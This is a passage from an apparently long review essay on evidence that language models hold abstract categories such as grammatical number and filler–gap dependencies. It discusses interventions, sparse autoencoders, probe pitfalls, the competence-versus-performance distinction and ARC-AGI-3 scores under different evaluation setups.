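Here b is the list of numbers for the sentence being changed, s is the list for the other sentence, and a is a direction. The formula gives b the same position as s along this direction and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Hao and Linzen had taken their directions from probes. Boguraev and colleagues instead used distributed alignment search, in which a training program adjusts the direction a, but not the model's weights, until the swap produces the expected next word.

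In the main test, they found a direction using six constructions and applied it to the seventh. They measured how far the swap shifted the model towards the expected continuation, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect. The averages below follow from their reported regression for Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters. "Animacy" means whether the filler is a person ("who") or a thing ("what").

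| Sentences tested | Effect at the filler | Effect at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Same constructions, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Same constructions, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

By the time the model reached the verb, the direction worked almost as well on a new construction as on the six used to find it, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the constructions share something the model uses. One control task required the model to choose between a full stop and "him" after verbs such as "ran" and "liked". The filler–gap directions had significantly less effect there, so what the constructions share isn't just a tendency to predict a full stop. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters gave similar results.

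But the shared category differs slightly from the one in grammar books. The usual accounts of these sentences give animacy no role, yet changing "who" to "what" weakened the effect more than changing the construction did.

Transfer was also stronger between more similar constructions. For example, it was higher by about 1.7 at the filler and 4.1 at the verb when two constructions were embedded under the same kind of word. In 16,622 sentences from the web, Boguraev and colleagues counted 504 relative clauses but only 6 pseudoclefts (such as "What the man built was a chair"). Rare constructions tended to benefit more from directions found in other constructions, and common ones were slightly better sources. The researchers suggest that common constructions occur often enough for a model to develop ways of processing them, which it then reuses for rarer ones.

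The evidence about frequency is fairly weak because it comes from only seven constructions and has two clear exceptions. Sentences like "Actually, the boy the man liked" were as rare as pseudoclefts but benefited little. Relative clauses were the most common construction but a poor source. Boguraev and colleagues attribute both exceptions to a lack of similarity with the other constructions. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact.

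Directions found in short sentences worked in only parts of longer ones, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". They worked up to "nurse", where nothing yet shows that the sentence will be longer. Their effect then fell at "said" and recovered by "liked". An exact symbol for "this sentence has a filler waiting for a gap" should have kept its value until the gap. The results better fit Smolensky's view that a category describes a network only roughly.

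### One category for several languages

English, French and Turkish all have grammatical number. A model could learn it separately for each language or use one representation for all of them. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) examined this in 23 languages, using Llama-3-8B, whose training text was over 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which its developers designed for these 23 languages.

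A single number in a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers first trained sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's list of numbers as a sum of a few features:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ vᵢ (summing over the features)

Each feature vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Most features have an activity of zero on any one text. The autoencoder learns its features without labels for number, gender or anything else.

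The researchers then trained probes for each grammatical concept in each language and identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When the researchers removed every feature that at least two languages shared, the probes' average accuracy on Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these shared features reduced accuracy to 64%.

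This shows that the model encodes categories in a form that many languages share. It doesn't show that the model uses them, because the researchers measured the effect on the probes, not on the model's output. To test whether it does, they had Llama translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they set the activity of a single feature to a fixed value. This often changed a translation from present to past tense, for example, without affecting its other grammatical properties.

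For some concepts, however, one feature was often not enough. The researchers had to adjust the strength for different languages, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense. Some features that strongly affected the probes also had little effect on what the model wrote. The experiment therefore shows that the model uses some of the categories, but this evidence is weaker than the evidence that it encodes them. The model may also be relying partly on meaning, as with the new words that Studdiford and Misra taught through pictures.

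### Abstractions outside grammar

A word's embedding can contain much of a model's information about the word, including its part of speech. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed this source of information by training a small transformer on symbols with no fixed meaning. The symbols stood for elements of mathematical groups, which are systems like clock arithmetic. On a four-hour clock, 3 + 2 = 1. In one sequence "k" might stand for 3, and in the next for 0. The model was given facts such as "kb = i" and had to complete others, using only the sequence to work out how the symbols behaved.

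Given enough facts, it did so with near-perfect accuracy, even when the fact it needed had not appeared in either order. It also succeeded with eight-element groups that the researchers had left out of its training.

When the answer had already appeared, one attention head did most of the copying. The researchers took each head's output from a sequence where copying was possible and inserted it into one where it was not. This head's output raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head's raised it by more than 0.08. When the sequence contained only the reversed fact, "bk = i", the same head's output still raised the probability by 0.48 on average. The head therefore acts on a regularity that covers every symbol, namely that order often does not matter. But it applied this regularity even in groups where order does matter, and then favoured the wrong answer.

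This supports the claim that a transformer can use an abstraction. Comparison with similar symbols from training can't explain the result, because no symbol has a lasting meaning. The head does retrieve a particular example from the sequence, so the model combines an abstraction with memory for examples. The experiment doesn't show that the abstraction is explicit. The model also had only four layers and was trained only on algebra. Even in algebra, it scored only about 60% on problems that required it to combine facts by associativity, the principle that (xy)z equals x(yz).

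*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) uses a task in which a person or model sees one of four invented words, such as "baf", answers "left" or "right", and learns whether the answer earned money. At some point all four correct answers reverse without warning. Someone who has learned each word separately must then make a mistake on every one, while someone who realises that the hidden situation has changed can correct the other three after one mistake.

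Zeng and Wang found that models showed such inference in fewer of their sessions than people did, and that larger models showed it more often. In the sessions that showed it, models got about 80% right on the trial immediately after the first mistake, and people got over 90%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because Zeng and Wang selected these sessions using accuracy on that same trial.

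The internal evidence is stronger. In sessions with inference, a probe trained to recognise the hidden situation under some conditions also tended to work under others. The difference between the two situations also lay along similar directions for different answers and rewards. Both findings support the claim that the models encoded the situation as a category separate from the particular words. When Zeng and Wang trained the upper layers to have more of this structure, inference became 2.7 times as common. This suggests the models use the category, but the extra training changed their weights and may have had other effects. A more direct test would switch the encoded situation in a model without this extra training and check whether all four answers reverse.

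In *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, Nordfors (2026) looked for patterns that recur across subjects, such as the tipping point, where a small change causes a sudden shift. Nordfors asked the language model Qwen3.8-27B to name the pattern and the subject of short texts. On a text about the collapse of an ecosystem, it named both correctly. With the "tipping point" neurons set to zero, it named the wrong pattern but still gave the subject as ecology. With the "ecology" neurons set to zero, it still described a tipping point but gave the subject as biophysics. Setting the same number of random neurons to zero made no such difference.

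Testing for damage in both directions is a good design because it rules out the explanation that one question is harder and fails first. If the result holds up, it supports the claim that the model uses a category of pattern that covers several subjects. But the paper illustrates the result with only 14 texts and four patterns, and does not explain how Nordfors chose the neurons. Each set contained about 4% of the model's neurons, and silencing them seems to have done wider damage. For example, without its "tipping point" neurons, the model called the text about ecosystems "Ecological Nonsense" and named the pattern as the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people overestimate their own competence. The evidence is too weak to support the paper's larger suggestion that such patterns are the mechanism of a language model's intelligence.

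### Can a researcher find any category by looking hard enough?

The most serious objection to these experiments is that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost anything. Boguraev and colleagues swapped a model's position along one straight direction. More generally, a researcher can use a rule called an alignment map to translate the model's numbers into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates between two inputs, and translate the result back. If the swaps change the model's output just as changing a variable in some algorithm would, the researcher concludes that the model implements that algorithm.

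A model could use either of two algorithms to choose between "is" and "are". One works out whether the subject is singular or plural and then picks the verb. The other identifies the subject and looks it up in a list that gives the verb for each noun separately. Both produce the same sentences, but only the first has a category of number. Looking inside the model was supposed to show which algorithm it uses.

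Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible function, a researcher can match either algorithm perfectly to the same network. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
2. Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
3. Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
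4. The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the network's layers in order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

In the proof, every input produces its own state, so the map can distinguish exactly which inputs are involved in a swap. It can then map that swap to a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, regardless of how the network would normally have reached it.

Their experiments show that this problem occurs in practice. They used texts like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". They looked for an algorithm with a variable that records the order of the names. With a flexible map, they matched this algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it to small trained models that couldn't do the task. The match was therefore no evidence that these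 models used the algorithm.

One reply is that an alignment map must predict new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on some names and tested it on others, it failed. This suggests the map had learned about those particular names rather than the order of names in general. But it had worked on new sentences with names from the training set, so researchers have to choose test cases that differ from the training cases in a relevant way.

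Another reply is to allow only linear maps. These can only rotate or reflect the model's coordinates, so there is less risk that the map itself supplies the algorithm. In the largest model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a linear map matched the algorithm well only once the model could do the task. They take this as some support for linear maps but say they cannot justify the restriction formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represented a causal variable non-linearly. That makes the restriction reasonable as a starting point, though researchers who use mostly linear methods would be unlikely to find an exception.

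*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even some linear maps, which are fairly simple, can connect features that are not causally related in the model. In one example, the subject's gender appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural, which it does not do in English. The paper also reports that pure rotations miss some meaningful representations, so a researcher who allows only rotations in order to avoid false discoveries may overlook real ones.

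The objection affects the experiments on grammar to different degrees. Hao and Linzen's result is fairly safe because they chose their directions by how well these separated singular from plural subjects, without regard to the verb, so the effect on the verb was a real prediction. Boguraev and colleagues' result is more vulnerable because they trained their direction to produce the effect they were looking for. But they allowed only one straight direction, and it worked on constructions it had not been trained on. A flexible map that had memorised its training sentences would be unlikely to do that. They could strengthen the result by repeating the search on a Pythia model with random weights, just as Hewitt and Liang tested probes on random labels.

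### What if a researcher finds nothing?

Researchers who fail to find a category inside a model may have looked in the wrong place. Hao and Linzen's intervention in layers 10 to 12 of BERT at first had no effect on the verb. The directions they used came from probes trained at the subject's position, but by that stage BERT had the number information at the verb. When Hao and Linzen trained new probes at the verb's position, the intervention on layer 12 reduced accuracy to 7.6%. Someone who had studied only those layers with the first probes might have concluded that BERT doesn't use number there.

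The information may also be in several places at once. In "The author that admires the teachers ___ happy", both "author" and "admires" indicate a singular subject. Changing BERT's internal values at the subject, or at both of these words, made no difference because the information was also present at other positions. For the same reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs a piece of information. A probe retrained after the removal might still find it.

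A linear probe could miss a category that the model encodes non-linearly. Suppose a model represents nouns by the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and verbs by (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the nouns from the verbs, but the product of the two numbers is positive for every noun and negative for every verb, so a later layer could easily tell them apart. A more flexible probe would find this category, but it might also learn one that the model doesn't have. *Refit the Probe* ran both kinds of probe on small networks trained on artificial tasks. In one case, the linear probe scored only 0.56, and the more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 0.53. This makes it less likely that the linear probe had missed a simple non-linear encoding.

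Finally, the model may divide words and sentences differently from linguists. In Brinkmann and colleagues' study, "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6% of their features, compared with an average of 13.9% for pairs of such categories. Many languages mark number and gender with the same word or ending, as French does with "il", so a combined "masculine singular" category might be more useful to a model than either category alone. A search for a pure category of number could then fail even though the model had a category that served much the same purpose. Futrell and Mahowald similarly refuse to conclude that models lack linguistic structure just because what they learn doesn't match a particular theory of syntax.

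A null result is stronger evidence if the researcher has tried several positions, layers and types of probe. Even then, it is mainly evidence against the category the researcher defined. To argue that a model has no category of nouns at all, a researcher would also have to rule out other ways of grouping the same words, such as separate classes for names, countable things and substances.

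## What does a model's failure to generalise show?

Suppose a small language model reads "I saw a blick" and is then asked which is better English, (1) "two blicks arrived" or (2) "two blick arrived". It wrongly answers "2". The model may have no category of nouns, or one that doesn't extend to new words. But it may also answer "2" to every question in this format because it has had little practice with numbered options, in which case its mistake is hardly evidence about nouns.

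### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they actually do under particular conditions. Noam Chomsky introduced the terms in 1965. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the word "swam", whereas one who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge needed to understand it.

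Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines, as psychologists already do in infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When experimenters showed babies some objects resting on a surface and others floating in mid-air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, so they apparently did expect unsupported objects to fall.

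Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak. This may be because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the syntax, so the vocal tract was not the only problem.

Firestone gives an example of each kind from image recognition. One program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seems bizarre until one learns that it had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the program more often than chance would predict. But other networks could not learn to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. No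 limit on eyesight or on the available answers seems to explain this. (These were an older kind of network, not transformers.)

Some people object to saying that a machine "knows" anything. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids the word by defining competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. On this definition, the claim that a model can apply a category to new words is about its competence, whereas a test score measures its performance.

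### From a failure to a missing category

A model's failure shows that it lacks the category only if a model with the category would have passed. This assumption may be false for several reasons, which lead to different predictions.

| Explanation of the failure | What we should then find |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the category | It fails however we test it |
| The test also demands some other ability | It succeeds when the test no longer needs that ability |
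| The prompt is unsuitable | It succeeds with different wording or clearer instructions |
| The model's category is narrower than the researcher's | It succeeds with some words or sentences and fails with others in a regular way |
| The model has the category but did not use it | Researchers can find the category inside the model, and the answers improve when they remove whatever interferes |

### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

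A researcher can test verb agreement by giving a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". Another way is to ask the model which word is most likely to come after those words. Answering requires the model to understand the question and report on its own predictions, as well as to know which verb is right.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. There were four tasks:

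- predicting the last word of 606 short texts
- choosing the more plausible ending in 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview"
- judging whether single sentences were good English
- choosing the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied"

The last two tasks used the same 735 pairs of sentences. For each task, Hu and Levy measured the probabilities directly and prompted the model in three ways.

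Measuring a model's probabilities directly almost always gave the best results. The models that did better than chance when asked about grammar did better comparing two sentences than judging one at a time. The less a question resembled ordinary next-word prediction, the less closely the answers matched the model's probabilities. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to an explicit question can't establish that a model lacks a piece of grammar. This weakens Katzir's argument from chatbots' failures, because Katzir also asked the models to compare sentences. But Hu and Levy did not show that the same problem caused Katzir's results. They could not test those chatbots because the developer did not release their probabilities.

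However, a higher score is not always more accurate. Direct measurement removes the difficulty of answering a question, but a model can still prefer "dogs bark" just because the two words often occur together.

### Extra demands and small models

In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) call the extra difficulties "task demands", a term from developmental psychology.

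A task demand is a challenge unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into stories adds a demand on reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

Hu and Frank expected such demands to affect weaker models most, as they affect younger children most. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, none of them trained as a chatbot. For number analogies and trick questions, they compared writing an answer with choosing between given answers. For word prediction and grammar, they compared explicit questions with direct measurement.

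The models generally did better on the less demanding version, and the gap was smaller in larger models. This relationship with size was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, only just, grammar (p = 0.046). It was not significant for the trick questions, on which larger models favoured the intuitive wrong answer more strongly. Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints of one model, OLMo 7B. On the less demanding versions, it showed its abilities in analogy and word prediction earlier in training.

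A researcher who used only explicit questions might therefore conclude that a category appears suddenly in large models, even though smaller ones already had it but could not handle the question. The evidence is weaker for grammar than for word prediction, though. The Pythia and OLMo models stayed close to 50% at every size when asked about grammar, so they show no sign of the gap shrinking as models grow.

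### When a probe and an answer disagree

If a model has a category but does not use it, a probe of its internal states might detect the category even when the model's answers do not reflect it. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) looks for such cases in two kinds of analogy. The rhetorical analogies were parallel phrases, such as "health might be wounded" and "life might die", from 80 Latin sermons by Augustine. The narrative analogies were different stories that illustrate the same proverb.

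For each phrase or story, a probe or a model had to rank other candidates by how parallel they were to it. The scores below are mean average precision, which is 1 if all the true parallels rank above the other candidates.

| Method | Rhetorical | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of Llama 1B | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama 1B, asked directly | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, asked directly | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, asked directly | 0.91 | 0.82 |
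| Distance between phrases alone | 0.98 | not tested |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that Llama encodes the rhetorical parallels but can't use them when asked. The last row gives a strong reason to doubt this. Parallel phrases usually stand close together, so a program given only the distance between two phrases did better than the probe. Adding Llama's internal states to that program raised its score only from 0.9843 to 0.9845. The probe may have detected only which phrases were near each other. When the researchers asked Llama directly, they shuffled the candidates to remove this clue. The gap between 0.93 and 0.18 could therefore come from the clue rather than from unused knowledge of rhetoric.

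The matching scores on stories are no more informative. When prompted directly, Llama ranked a true parallel above a false one 49% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The prompt was also hard for such a small model, which had to score 20 candidates in a fixed format and explain its top three. A better test would use false candidates that were as close to the original phrase as the true ones.

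Arithmetic provides clearer evidence of unused ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe work by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. The network developed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier kept interfering. It scored well on new sums only after further training had removed those answers, so an earlier test would have underestimated what it had learned.

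### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% (ARC Prize, *Results*), using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

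In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes how the two setups differed for an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps its reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize tested both setups with different amounts of reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
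|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model's weights were the same throughout, so the differences do not reflect what it had learned in training. Someone who saw only the 17.5% figure would have badly underestimated the model.

However, the setup does not explain all the progress since March. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, without the extra help.

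Which setup is fairer depends on the ability being tested. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes its models' poor results partly to the generic setup, while ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to succeed with it. The adapted setup is the better test of whether a model can work out the rules of a new game, because losing its earlier reasoning is a separate handicap. But deciding what to write down is part of managing a long task alone, so the generic setup is the better test of that ability.

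The games also provide some evidence of abstraction. GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, such as "rotate=(49,18)" for the position of the rotation control. On the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, which would be hard to do by trial and error. The notes are separate symbols, so they come closer to explicit categories than a direction in embedding space does. A researcher could test whether the model relies on the notes by swapping the positions of two controls in them and checking whether it then presses the wrong one.

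Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the symbolic notes but points out that we don't know how robust this ability is or how the system works. The adapted setup makes it even harder to learn how the system works, because even ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the setup preserves. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so success in them is only indirect evidence about categories such as noun, which have atypical members and exceptions.

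### When is the excuse a good one?

If a defender can always blame the test, no failure will count against a model. Katzir rejects all such excuses. As Hu and Levy explain the argument, a model calculates its next-word probabilities the same way every time, so its behaviour directly reflects its competence. But a shop's till also works the same way every time, and it can add correctly while a faulty display shows the wrong total. The defender still has to show that something other than a lack of competence caused the model's failure.

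Millière and Rathkopf require the extra demand to lower performance and to be conceptually independent of the ability under test. In Hu and Levy's experiments, having to choose between "1" and "2" lowers performance, and it is independent because someone can know which verb is right without being able to answer numbered questions.

It is unclear whether trouble with counting explains why language models fail some letter puzzles. In one such puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves two places forward. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse when the puzzles used a scrambled alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting positions in the new alphabet. A researcher could check this by asking the models only which letter comes two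 places after O in the scrambled alphabet. If they can answer that but still fail the puzzles, trouble with counting is a poor explanation for the failures.

Help given to a model must also not supply the ability being tested. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at verb agreement in sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, whereas the models had received none. With a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences. The examples may have clarified the task or taught the models the pattern. Using examples of a different grammatical pattern would help to separate these explanations, since they could clarify the task without teaching the pattern being tested.

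Researchers can therefore test whether a failure is due to performance if they name the obstacle and predict what will happen without it. Wilson and colleagues did this when they considered whether "blork" might be a verb with no passive. Each time a researcher removes a plausible obstacle and the model still fails, the case that it lacks the category becomes stronger. How much stronger depends on how likely a model with the category would have been to succeed.

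### What the errors have in common

Two models can have the same low score for very different reasons. Suppose each has to identify who did what in 20 active and 20 passive sentences, with these invented results:

| Model | Active sentences right | Passive sentences right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 40 |
| B | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 20 of 40 |

Model A may be guessing, perhaps because it lacks the relevant grammar or did not understand the task. Model B has almost certainly learned a pattern that covers many sentences but is wrong for passives. A model that guessed would get two or fewer passives right only about once in 5,000 attempts, while a model that treated the first noun as the doer nine times out of ten would do so about two-thirds of the time.

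The errors therefore show what Model B relies on, which its total score does not. They also suggest what to test next, such as a question in which both nouns come before the verb. If errors became more common as sentences got longer, that would suggest a different problem, perhaps difficulty keeping track of the subject.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* took a similar approach to two models that had failed almost completely, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. It examined 160 of their recorded games, which suggest that the models understood more than their scores indicate. In some games, a model formed a correct hypothesis and then abandoned it. In others, it kept a wrong one. A common failure was to recognise the effect of a single action but misunderstand the game as a whole.

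A model's errors can also look worse than they are because people make different ones. Millière warns against expecting near-perfect accuracy from models while ignoring people's mistakes, a bias the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. For example, a model that gets 85% of verbs right may be doing as well as people.

Millière and Rathkopf describe a related bias, mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model's method can't be general if it differs from ours. They give the example of a model that adds by an unfamiliar procedure. If the procedure works for new numbers, the model can add, whereas a model that looks up memorised sums cannot. By the same standard, Model B's reliance on word order is a defect because it gives the wrong answer for passives, and it would still be a defect if people did the same.
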